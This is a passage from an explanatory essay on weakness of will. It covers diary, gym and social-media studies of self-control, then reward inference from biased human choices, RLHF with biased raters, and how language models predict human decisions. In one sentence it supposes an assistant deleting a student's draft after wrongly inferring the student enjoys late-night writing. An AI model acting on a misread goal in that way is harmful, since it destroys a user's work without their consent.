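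If miscalculation explains the gap, the people with help should mostly keep to their plans, and few should pay for either restriction. If a conflict of wants explains it, the people with help should still switch to the film as often as those without. Some should pay to have the film taken away, but hardly any should pay for the limit on work. If as many pay for the limit as for removing the film, their answers are probably noise.

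People might also drop the plan because they slept badly on Wednesday, so the researchers would have to ask what had changed. Asking which option each person now thinks is best would help the researchers tell akrasia from a change of mind.

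## How often people fail to do what they judge best

Experiments can show why people drop their plans, but not how often they do so in an ordinary week. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues tried to find out by giving 205 adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, a device that beeped seven times a day for a week. At each beep, people reported whether they wanted something or had wanted something in the past half-hour. If so, they recorded how much the desire conflicted with their goals, whether they had tried to resist it, and whether they had given in.

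Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food or sleep. About 47% of the desires conflicted at least mildly with a goal, and about 20% conflicted with one quite a lot or more. Participants tried to resist 42% of their desires. They acted on 17% of the desires they tried to resist, compared with 70% of those they didn't.

These figures imply about 570 failures (7,827 × 0.42 × 0.174), or nearly three per person. The beeps covered only part of each day, so the true number is probably higher, perhaps one or two per person each day.

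When people tried to resist desires they had rated "irresistible", the top of the scale, they gave in only about 26% of the time. This is evidence against Gary Watson's view that weak-willed people cannot resist their desires, although he could reply that nobody could have resisted the desires in that 26%. Trying to resist hardly helped people who had drunk heavily. They acted on 55% of the desires they tried to resist and 66% of those they didn't.

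Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012), in *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, broke the same data down by type of desire. People did worst with media, such as social networks and email, giving in 42% of the times they tried to resist. They were also bad at resisting work, but much better at resisting sex and spending. A man who means to spend the evening with his family but opens his laptop to work has the reverse of Ruth's problem.

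People gave in slightly more often if they had already resisted other desires that day, as ego depletion would predict. But the link was barely statistically significant, and days full of temptation may differ from other days in many ways.

The diary doesn't quite measure akrasia, because the researchers asked whether a desire conflicted with a goal, not whether the person thought they ought to resist it. A dieter can agree that cake conflicts with her diet and still think it worth eating at her sister's wedding. Trying to resist is a better sign of what she judges best, but if she holds out for ten minutes and then eats the cake, she may have changed her mind. People also rated the conflict last, after saying whether they had given in, so anyone whose judgement had shifted towards the temptation may have reported less conflict than they first felt.

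Studies that use beepers to ask people what they want will also miss many cases in which people fail to do something. For *Self-control failure scenarios in daily life*, Veilleux, Hill and colleagues collected 887 usable descriptions of recent self-control failures from more than 200 people. In many of them, people reported no competing pleasure, only an urge to avoid or put off what they had meant to do. For example, one person had put off an awkward conversation with a brother for weeks.

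### What counts as resisting

A later diary study, *Self-control in daily life* (Milyavskaya, Saunders and Inzlicht, 2021), found a much higher failure rate. In it, 197 people, most of them students, reported 4,462 desires and also said whether they had had the opportunity to satisfy each one. They had the opportunity for only 67% of the desires. In those cases, they gave in to 94% of the desires they didn't resist at all and 58% of those they resisted at least slightly.

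Part of the difference between 58% and 17% comes from those missing opportunities. In the Würzburg study, someone who craved chocolate, tried to resist and had none in the house counted as having resisted successfully. Participants acted on 70% of the desires they didn't resist, so perhaps the other 30% were impossible to satisfy at the time. If the same was true of the desires they tried to resist, they gave in to 0.174/0.7, or about 25%, of those they could have satisfied.

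Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how the researchers counted resistance. Hofmann and colleagues asked people to answer yes or no. Milyavskaya and colleagues used a scale from 1 to 7 and counted any answer above 1, which would include someone who thinks "I really shouldn't" while taking a biscuit. They were right to leave out desires that people had no chance to satisfy when measuring akrasia, but an answer just above 1 is weak evidence that someone thought they ought to resist.

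The students who used willpower had about twice the odds of holding out, and so did those who left the situation. This is surprising because a leading theory predicts that changing the situation works better than fighting a desire once people feel it. Students who combined several methods did best. In about 9% of cases, people couldn't satisfy a desire because they had arranged their surroundings to prevent it, an everyday commitment device.

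### People who meet fewer temptations

Hofmann and colleagues found that people who scored high on a self-control questionnaire had weaker desires, which conflicted less with their goals, than people who scored low. At similar levels of conflict, high scorers tried to resist about 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for low scorers, and were no better at resisting when they tried. High scorers weren't just taking a milder view of the same temptations, because independent raters also considered the kinds of desires they had less of a problem.

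*Beyond Resistance* (Wenzel, Friese and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four other sets of diaries, which held 32,049 reports from 559 people and included the set from Milyavskaya's team. People with high self-control again had weaker conflicts. They acted on desires that conflicted with a goal about as much as anyone else, but acted more on desires that conflicted with nothing. Wenzel and colleagues call this strategic indulgence, meaning that people enjoy themselves when it will do no harm.

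The evidence for strategic indulgence is not as strong as the evidence for weaker conflicts. In the two sets of diaries that the researchers held back to test the idea, the link with self-control was smaller and not statistically significant. The diaries also don't show that anybody planned to indulge at those times. Someone who finishes their work by six may just have more evenings when watching a film doesn't conflict with anything.

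If this is how self-control works, a low number of failures is little evidence that someone resists temptation well. A person who gives in to two of ten temptations a week fails at the same rate as one who gives in to ten of fifty. Ruth might therefore do better to leave the phone at the office than to practise ignoring it.

### Intentions that come to nothing

Psychologists have much more evidence on whether people do what they say they will. In most of these studies, people state an intention, such as exercising three times next week, and researchers later check what they did. Sheeran and Webb (2016) conclude in *The Intention–Behavior Gap* that people carry out about half of their intentions. Across 422 studies, the correlation between intentions and later behaviour averaged 0.53, so intentions account for about 28% of the variation in what people do. Most of the mismatch comes from people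 who intend to change and don't, rather than from people who act without intending to.

Even that correlation may exaggerate the effect of intentions. People who already run every morning also intend to run, but they may do it more from habit than because of the intention. Webb and Sheeran therefore combined 47 experiments in which researchers had strengthened some people's intentions and compared those people with a control group. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by only 0.36. If both follow bell curves, someone from the first group will have a stronger intention than someone from the control group about 68% of the time, but will do more of what they intended only about 60% of the time.

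These studies measure the gap between what people plan and what they later do. Akrasia is only one cause of that gap. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young people forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when they had to divide their attention. People also miss their chance, fail to prepare, or change their minds, sometimes sensibly. Ruth's evening would count as one broken intention whether she forgot about the report, decided at seven that it could wait, or scrolled until eleven while thinking she ought to write.

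If-then plans, such as "If I have finished dinner, then I will open the report," help people act on their intentions. In 94 studies, these plans improved follow-through by an average of 0.65 standard deviations. They make people quicker to notice the right moment, so they probably help people carry out some intentions they would otherwise have forgotten. But they also help people resist temptations and break habits, so the improvement doesn't show how often people fail to act on their intentions because they forget.

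The proportion of intentions that people keep also depends on which intentions researchers ask about. A review, *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (2022), reports that strong intentions change less over time and predict behaviour better than weak ones. A survey of vague hopes for the new year should therefore find more failures than a survey of firm plans for tomorrow. People also keep more of their intentions when the task is easy.

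### Gym members who stay at home

Diaries and surveys rely on people's own reports, which may be wrong. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier used attendance records from three New England health clubs, where staff swiped a member's card at every visit. They focused on 866 people who paid by the month without a large employer subsidy. In their first six months, these members paid an average of $75.26 and went 4.36 times per month, or about $17.27 a visit. They could have bought a ten-visit pass for $100, or $10 a visit.

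Four in five gym members on monthly contracts would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, they lost an average of about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they spent. At $75.26 a month, a member has to go at least eight times for the contract to cost less than a pay-per-visit pass. When the researchers asked 48 gym-goers in a shopping mall how often they expected to go the following month, the average answer was 9.5, while actual members went an average of 4.17 times a month. The survey was small and covered different people, but if members had similar expectations, the monthly contract would have looked like a bargain when they signed it.

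DellaVigna and Malmendier think members were probably too confident, either about how easy it would be to fit in a visit or about their self-control, like the naive chooser who always expects to write the report next Saturday. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the findings. A more flattering explanation is that members chose a flat fee so that each visit would feel free and they would go more often. These members could pay more per visit without making a mistake. But wanting this incentive wouldn't lead them to overestimate how often they will go, and it doesn't easily explain why they would wait to cancel. On average, members' contracts ended more than two full months after their last visit.

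Of all this evidence, the gym records come closest to measuring the gap between the best action and the one people find, because the researchers knew of a cheaper option that members hadn't taken. If the mall survey is a fair guide, the records also show a gap between what members expected to do and what they did. They can't identify akrasia, because a member who stays at home with a cold leaves the same record as one who stays at home thinking she ought to go.

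### How much scrolling is a failure of self-control?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment much closer to Ruth's evening, run in 2020 with roughly 2,000 American adults. It had two main treatments. Temporary payments for using social media less continued to reduce use after they stopped, which suggests that social media is habit-forming. A commitment device that let people limit their own future screen time also reduced use substantially, which suggests that they had problems with self-control.

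The effect of the limits doesn't by itself show how large the problem is. Allcott and colleagues also found that people were partly unaware of their lack of self-control, so they may have set their limits too loosely. People also paid too little attention to how using social media today makes them want it more tomorrow. The researchers therefore fitted an economic model to the results to estimate how much people would use social media without self-control problems. They attributed 31% of use to those problems.

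The estimate concerns the gap between what people want for later and what they choose when the time comes. It counts the extra use as a mistake, which not every economist would accept. It also can't distinguish people who believed they should stop as they scrolled from those who had changed their minds. Some people may have set a limit without much thought, as many gym members seem to have accepted contracts, and a limit set that way still reduces use.

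In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the share at about a third. This estimate comes from the same experiment, so it doesn't show whether people find social media harder to put down now than they did in 2020.

### Why there is no single rate

| What the researchers counted | Rate | What else it may include |
|---|---|---|
| Desires that people resisted and still acted on, as a share of all desires (Hofmann and colleagues) | 7% | Changes of mind |
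| Resisted desires that people acted on (Hofmann and colleagues) | 17% | Changes of mind |
| The same, for media only (Hofmann and colleagues) | 42% | Changes of mind |
| Desires that people could satisfy, resisted at least slightly and acted on (Milyavskaya and colleagues) | 58% | Changes of mind, half-hearted resistance |
| Intentions that people didn't carry out (Sheeran and Webb) | About 50% | Forgetting, missed chances, changes of mind |
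| Social media use due to self-control problems (Allcott and colleagues) | 31% | Changes of mind |

People plausibly give in to between a quarter and three fifths of the temptations that they try to resist and could satisfy. The lower figure is the Würzburg one, corrected for cases where people had no opportunity to give in, and the higher is from the later diaries. For akrasia, the lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because people who say they tried to resist are more likely to have thought they should. But even a quarter could be too high if many of them no longer thought so by the time they gave in.

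The range also leaves out people who think they ought to stop but make no effort to. They are akratic too, and perhaps the clearest cases, like J. L. Austin calmly helping himself to a second portion of ice cream. The diaries can't show how many such people there are, because participants weren't asked what they judged best overall.

Even with perfect reports, the failure rate would depend on which desires are counted. The roughly 570 failures in Würzburg were 17% of the desires people tried to resist but only 7% of all their desires. The rate would also depend on the temptation, such as a phone or a shopping trip, and on whether the person had been drinking. No rate can be calculated for missed options like Ruth's shared folder, because nobody can list all the better things a person might have done that week.

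## Can a system learn what people want from flawed choices?

The diary researchers could ask people whether they had tried to resist a temptation, but a food-delivery app usually has only its customers' orders. Reward inference means working out a person's goals from behaviour like this, usually by computer. The "reward" is a set of numbers representing how much the person wants each outcome, much the same as utility.

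To get from actions back to goals, a system needs an assumption about how goals lead to actions. If it assumed that people always choose the best option, it couldn't make sense of a single slip. Most systems therefore use the noisy-rational model, also known as Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but make random errors. The probability of choosing option *a* is

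P(*a*) ∝ exp(θ·*U*(*a*)),

where *U*(*a*) is the utility of *a*, and ∝ means "in proportion to", with the probabilities of all the options adding up to 1. The number θ measures how reliably the person picks better options. (Many papers call it β, but it has nothing to do with the β of present bias.) At a θ of 0 people choose at random, and as θ rises they make fewer and fewer mistakes. With two options and a θ of 1, they pick the better one 73% of the time if it is better by 1, and 95% of the time if it is better by 3.

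### A doughnut or a salad

Suppose a doughnut gives someone 6 units of pleasure now and 8 units of displeasure later, while a salad gives 0 at both times. If their β is 0.5 and their δ is 1, they value the doughnut at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2 when choosing. When they set present bias aside, they value it at 6 − 8 = −2, so they think the salad is better. But with a θ of 1, they still buy the doughnut on 88% of visits.

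A system that uses the noisy-rational model can reproduce that 88% only by making the doughnut worth 2 more than the salad, so it infers that the person wants doughnuts. A system that uses the right model of present bias infers that the person thinks the doughnut is worse. Both systems predict the same lunches, so watching more lunches won't show which is right.

Knowing that the person has present bias isn't enough either. If the system knows that the pleasure is 6, it can infer from the purchases only that β times the later cost is 4. The cost could be 8 with a β of 0.5, which makes the doughnut a mistake, or 5 with a β of 0.8, which makes it worth eating. If the system knows that β is 0.5 but doesn't know the pleasure, the pleasure might be 3 and the later cost 2. The doughnut would still be worth 2 at the counter, and the person would be right to buy it.

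Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, proved that the problem is general. In almost any single setting, a system can't narrow down someone's goals enough to work out what they would do without present bias, even if it has a correct model of how they discount the future and can watch them indefinitely.

In one example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising later has a value of −16, and the benefit after that is worth 30. When deciding whether to join, someone who discounts hyperbolically gives these values weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. When the time comes to exercise, the effort has full weight and the benefit has a weight of 1/2, so exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1. A naive person joins and then stays at home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't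 join, just like someone who would get no benefit from exercise.

### Three readings of the same behaviour

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made a more radical argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into goals and a planner, which turns the goals into actions and includes the person's biases. Behaviour shows only what the two produce together, so even a complete description of what the person would do in every possible situation would fit at least three explanations perfectly.

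- **Rational.** The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- **Anti-rational.** The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst option.
- **Goal-free.** The person wants nothing, and their planner produces these actions whatever their goals are.

On the anti-rational reading, the person at the counter hates doughnuts and buys them for that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't reject this absurd-sounding explanation by preferring simpler ones, as scientists normally would. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation.

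1. Anyone who has the planner and the goals can run one on the other and get the behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
2. Each of the three readings is that description plus a line or two, such as "the reward is 1 for doing this and 0 for anything else". They are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.
3. A sensible explanation also has to say which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, so it is longer.

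In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A full explanation would have to cover details such as how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The third step is the weakest, and the paper offers it only as a conjecture. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Even if the third step failed, though, the sensible explanation would only tie with the absurd ones, and we still couldn't identify it by its simplicity. Reversing both the goals and the planner in the sensible explanation also produces an explanation of about the same length, with exactly the wrong goals.

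People nevertheless judge each other's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which don't come from watching behaviour alone. One might be that people who say they want to quit smoking, and keep trying to, are not secretly aiming to fail.

### Giving the system a list of biases

A programmer can supply such assumptions by listing a few ways people go wrong. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for imaginary people walking to lunch across a simple map. Alice sets off along the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the shop, and reaches the café.

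The program considers many possible versions of each walker. The versions differ in how much they like each restaurant, which restaurants they believe are open, how strongly they discount the future, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how many random errors they make. The program calculates how likely each version is to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to update that version's probability.

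The program infers that Alice either makes many random errors or is naive and prefers the café, but not strongly enough to resist a doughnut when she is near one. Beth's detour could mean that she is sophisticated and avoiding temptation, or that she was heading for a noodle shop and didn't know it was closed.

In another test, someone ends up at the doughnut shop on two lunches out of three. Under a model without present bias, these choices imply that they prefer doughnuts, but the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they prefer the café. That is only slightly above even odds, which seems reasonable after three lunches.

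Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They gave the highest ratings to the explanations that Alice had given in to temptation and that Beth had avoided it. This supports the idea that people share normative assumptions, but because Alice and Beth are fictional, it can't show that those assumptions are true.

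### Learning the bias from data

A program like this can find only the biases on its list. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the work would take. If the list contains only present bias, a system might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

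Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner itself by training a neural network on the choices of simulated people with various biases. Without assumptions, the network could still settle on the anti-rational reading, so they assumed that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the system already knows the person's goals in some of the tasks.

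Learning the bias could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned much less precisely than a standard algorithm, which reduced accuracy by more than learning the bias improved it. The researchers concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need some built-in knowledge of human biases.

### When a bias gives people away

If a system knows how someone goes wrong, it can use their mistakes to learn how strongly they prefer one option to another. Someone who never errs picks the salad every time, whether it is better by 1 or by 3. Someone who follows the noisy-rational model with a θ of 1 picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

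In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found the same effect with systematic biases. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random decision problems and gave the system the correct model of each. Seven of the eight, at one or more strengths, made the simulated people's goals easier to infer than perfectly rational behaviour did.

They also simulated a driver who might have any of four sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the preferences, so the system learned almost nothing about them. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would swerve off the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and watching this driver removed about half the system's uncertainty.

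In the same simulations by Chan and colleagues, a system that treated systematically biased people as noisy-rational could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In many cases the system did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

No model of human choice will ever be exact, so reward inference is useful only if small errors in the model do limited harm. Hong and colleagues prove that small errors can do great harm in some cases but only limited harm in others. They are fairly optimistic, because in their worst case a person departs from the model at exactly the actions the system observes, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

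Their reassuring proof depends on a condition called log-concavity. Roughly, if an option becomes less attractive as some reward grows, it must not become attractive again as the reward grows further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. The researchers found a simple navigation problem that violates this natural-sounding condition.

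They also tested their prediction on ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers made the system's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of where they were trying to land steadily improved. But the system only had to learn a single number, the position of the landing pad, and one that has to learn everything a person cares about can be wrong in many more ways.

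In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that if a system's assumptions about a person's discount rate, or about what the person's actions lead to, are even slightly wrong, the goal it infers may be almost unrelated to the true one.

Suppose a system estimates someone's δ at 0.9 per day. By that estimate, a gain of 9,000 today followed by a loss of 10,000 tomorrow is worth 9,000 − 0.9 × 10,000 = 0. The system can include this pair of payoffs in the person's goals without changing any of its predictions, so the person's behaviour can't rule it out. But if the true δ is 0.91, the pair is worth −100, a loss that far outweighs any doughnut.

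Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error as the distance between the numbers in the two goals. Doubling every number in a goal can produce a large distance without changing which actions are best. If a doughnut's value changes from 0.01 to −0.01, the distance is tiny, but the best action changes from getting the doughnut to avoiding it.

That criticism seems right. But the pessimistic proof concerns a guarantee that must hold for every conceivable goal, including bizarre ones with enormous payoffs that cancel out. If no payoff in the example could exceed 10, the same error in δ would change the total by only 0.1. Skalse and Abate agree that ruling out some goals in advance might help, as long as the true goal isn't among them. The optimistic proof doesn't cover what happens when a system acts on the inferred goal in a new setting, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge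 that some settings can magnify a small error.

### Setting θ for each kind of feedback

Skalse and Abate found that a system with the wrong θ can still rank a person's options correctly if it has unlimited observations, because changing θ only multiplies all the utilities by the same amount. With few observations, though, θ matters a great deal.

Someone whose real θ is 1 will pick the worse of two options 27% of the time when it is worse by 1. A system that sets their θ to 5 predicts this only 0.7% of the time, so it will treat the slip as strong evidence that the person wanted the worse option. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that overestimating θ does much more damage than underestimating it, which mostly makes the system more cautious.

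The researchers recommend measuring θ separately for each kind of feedback. People can show a robot what to do, say which of two routes they prefer, or stop the robot partway, and some of these are harder to do well than others. To measure θ, the researchers gave people a goal and counted how often those people made mistakes pursuing it.

In a study of seven users, the controls for demonstrating a route were deliberately slippery. Fitting θ improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people got right nearly every time. In simulations, fitting θ also helped when people were short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic, so it is only a partial substitute for knowing the bias.

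### Preference data for language models

Developers now use the noisy-rational model when they train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score. Under the noisy-rational model, the bigger the difference between the two scores, the more likely people are to prefer the answer with the higher score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. They usually give every comparison the same θ, as if all raters were equally reliable on every question.

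These scores have the same weakness as the doughnut purchases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the comparisons determine only the differences between scores, and only for the kinds of answers raters compared. The scores also depend on how the developers combine the judgments of raters who disagree. The survey concludes that the scores can produce a useful chatbot without measuring what is good for anybody.

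*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for biased raters by changing θ from one comparison to the next. It illustrates the bias with a well-known puzzle about Linda, who is outspoken and studied philosophy. Most people think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias led the rater to the chosen answer, and the method lowers θ as that estimate rises.

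Suppose three of four raters wrongly choose the feminist bank teller. If θ is 1 for everyone, the reward model scores the wrong answer 1.1 higher than the right one. If θ is instead 0.1 for those three and 0.9 for the fourth, the best-fitting scores are about 1.7 higher for the right answer.

Horter and colleagues report that chatbots trained this way chose unbiased answers significantly more often and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But the researchers simulated the raters, usually making them prefer the biased answer three times out of four, and used questions where they could label one answer as unbiased. The method also reduces the weight of a suspicious choice but doesn't reverse it, so if all four raters had picked the feminist bank teller, the reward model would still have learned the wrong answer, though more weakly.

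This method also relies on normative assumptions, because the second language model has to identify what counts as a bias. It was sometimes wrong, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct it. Unlike a probability puzzle, a lunch order has no right answer that experts agree on.

### What breaks the tie

More observations of the same kind don't help, so a system has to change the situation or ask for another kind of evidence. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial solution to reward inference that sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This solution fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can fail when circumstances change, so experiments that change the circumstances can help identify the true reward.

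The easiest change for the doughnut is to take the order a day early. Both the pleasure and the downside are then in the future, so the doughnut is worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1, and the person orders it only 27% of the time. Someone without present bias who really gained 2 from a doughnut would still order it 88% of the time.

Even if the system doesn't know β, it can learn from the early orders that β times the doughnut's overall value is −1. The overall value must therefore be negative, but it could be −2 or −4, depending on β. This assumes that nothing else differs between the two orders, such as how hungry the person is.

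The system also needs to assume that people choose better when the temptation is a day away. Some economists in the dispute over true preferences reject this assumption. The early orders would also fit an anti-rational person whose planner made the opposite mistake when choosing in advance.

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) consider someone who learns by trial and error which option is best, while a system sees the choices but not how they turn out. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80% of the time, but the customer appreciates only three quarters of the good ones. This customer will behave exactly like an unbiased customer of a restaurant that serves good meals 60% of the time, so the system can't tell them apart however long it watches. The system could experiment instead of only watching, but some experiments would be unpleasant for the user.

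Biechy and colleagues show that a system can detect confirmation bias by arranging a run of bad outcomes. An unbiased customer stops going to a restaurant after enough bad meals, while one who is already sure the restaurant is good explains them away and comes back. The test doesn't work on the customer who fails to recognize a quarter of the good meals, because bad meals seem bad to that customer too. It also requires giving people bad outcomes on purpose, which few would want an assistant to do.

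Asking people what they want is kinder, and a system can treat each answer as another noisy choice, with its own θ. If the customer says every afternoon that they should have had the salad, that is evidence against the noisy-rational reading of their orders. But the system has to assume that people are usually sincere and know what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their own values changed with the order of the questions, so one answer shouldn't count for much.

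Corrections help too, depending on when people make them. If the app suggests a salad at noon and the customer changes it to a doughnut, present bias could explain the correction as easily as the original orders. The system learns more if the customer goes into the settings on Sunday evening and blocks doughnuts until Friday, which is a commitment device like Beth's detour.

When a system knows the goal of a task, it can detect a person's bias directly from where they fall short. However, Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone may get a colleague's lunch order exactly right because they won't be eating it, then buy a doughnut for themselves.

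## How closely do AI systems now match human choices?

An AI system can match human choices by predicting what people will choose, as a delivery app does when it puts doughnuts at the top of a customer's screen, or by choosing as people would in its own decisions. Doing one doesn't guarantee doing the other. A system could predict exactly which bad bets people take without ever taking one itself, or have many human biases and still predict that everyone else will be sensible.

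### Predictions that are too rational

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, to predict which of two gambles people would take. At least 15 people had already chosen between the gambles in each of the 9,831 pairs used. One pair might be $4 for certain and a 50% chance of $10. The second option has the higher expected value, $5, but many people would take the $4.

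When GPT-4o reasoned step by step to predict people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with picking the higher expected value, compared with 0.48 for people's actual choices. The predictions were still somewhat informative, with a correlation of 0.61 with what people chose, but they greatly overestimated how well people choose between gambles. Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but had an even lower correlation with people's choices, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed not to use the probabilities at all. GPT-4o's predictions were closer to human choices when the researchers asked it what monkeys would do.

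People make much the same mistake about each other. In another task, the models had to infer what someone liked from which of several sets of objects that person had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those of human observers, who also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A model can therefore describe human behaviour in a way that people find convincing and still predict it badly, so asking people whether a model seems human is a poor test. These models date from 2024, and their scores are weak evidence about the best current models, but the problem with the test remains.

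### Centaur and its critics

Maia got better at predicting chess moves by learning from human games, and the same approach works for psychology experiments. In 2025 a team led by Marcel Binz trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open language model, on transcripts of 160 experiments containing over ten million choices by more than 60,000 people. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for each experiment, and it also did well on some unfamiliar tasks.

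*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) took information away from Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when the instructions were deleted, and also when the instructions told it to always answer J. When given only the list of keys each person had pressed, it beat them on two. The paper concludes that Centaur doesn't really understand the tasks and relies on superficial patterns, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their answers.

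That conclusion goes a little too far. Someone who has pressed the same key six times in a row may well press it again, and a good predictor should take that into account. It also shouldn't expect J every time if the transcript shows the person pressing other keys. Centaur also did best when it had the full text. But the tests do show that a high score doesn't prove a model has understood the task, which matters when the task changes. If an experimenter announced halfway through that the red button now loses money instead of earning it, people would stop pressing it at once, while a model that had learned only their habits would predict another press.

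In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the criticism on smaller models they had trained on the same data. In 27 experiments, they removed more and more of the text and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained. A score of 0% means a model did no better than treating every answer as equally likely.

| What the models could read | Advantage over guessing that survived |
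|---|---|
| The full text | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Past choices and the layout of each trial, with the details of what people saw and were told hidden | −12% |
| Past choices only, plus a list of the possible answers | −26% |

The predictions depend heavily on the details of each trial but, as the critique found, little on the instructions. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. The predictions barely changed in a task where every question was independent, but changed when each offer depended on the person's last answer, as a good predictor's should.

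This is strong evidence that such models use more than past choices, although the table may exaggerate it. A model with no useful information could still score 0% by giving every option equal probability. These models scored below 0%, perhaps because vague phrases in place of actual numbers were unlike anything in their training. Oh and Gobet also ran these tests on their own models, not on Centaur itself.

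A model with only 0.6 billion parameters could match Centaur at predicting new participants' choices in familiar experiments. Size mattered much more on 18 unfamiliar experiments. All fourteen models that Oh and Gobet trained beat the best untrained model, which had 14 billion parameters, on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the unfamiliar ones. Oh and Gobet suggest using these models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave unexplained. They don't regard the models themselves as theories of the mind. Other teams have trained similar models on surveys, economics experiments and social media posts.

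### Why helpful models predict people less well

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and reason correctly. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) found that post-training makes models worse at predicting human choices. The study collected nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. In almost every comparison, the pretrained model predicted these responses better than its post-trained version did.

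The effect is small but growing. Across four generations of Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, the gap rose from 0.02 standard deviations to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, even though the pretrained versions kept improving. After post-training, a model's most likely answer also matches people's less often, so post-trained models don't do worse only because they nearly always give the same answer while people's answers vary.

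The gap was largest for tasks about language and reasoning. Pretrained models may learn human reasoning mistakes from their training text, and post-training then replaces those mistakes with correct answers. This could partly explain why GPT-4o, which is post-trained, predicted that people would gamble so rationally.

Adding facts about the participant, such as age, nationality and education, changed the fit by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. Further training on human choices works much better. It improved Centaur's predictions by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks it had not seen before.

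### When the systems choose for themselves

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put classic psychology questions to twelve models and recorded the models' own choices. In the first question of one pair, someone receives $1,000 and chooses between $500 more for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, they receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, the certain option leaves them with $1,500 and the gamble with $1,000 or $2,000. Yet most people take the certain option in the first question and the gamble in the second.

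On six questions about preferences, larger and newer models tended to answer more like people. Claude 3 Opus gave the usual human answer to four, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one. On ten questions about beliefs, which test how well someone reasons from evidence, larger and newer models tended to answer more rationally. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten right, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash got five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two.

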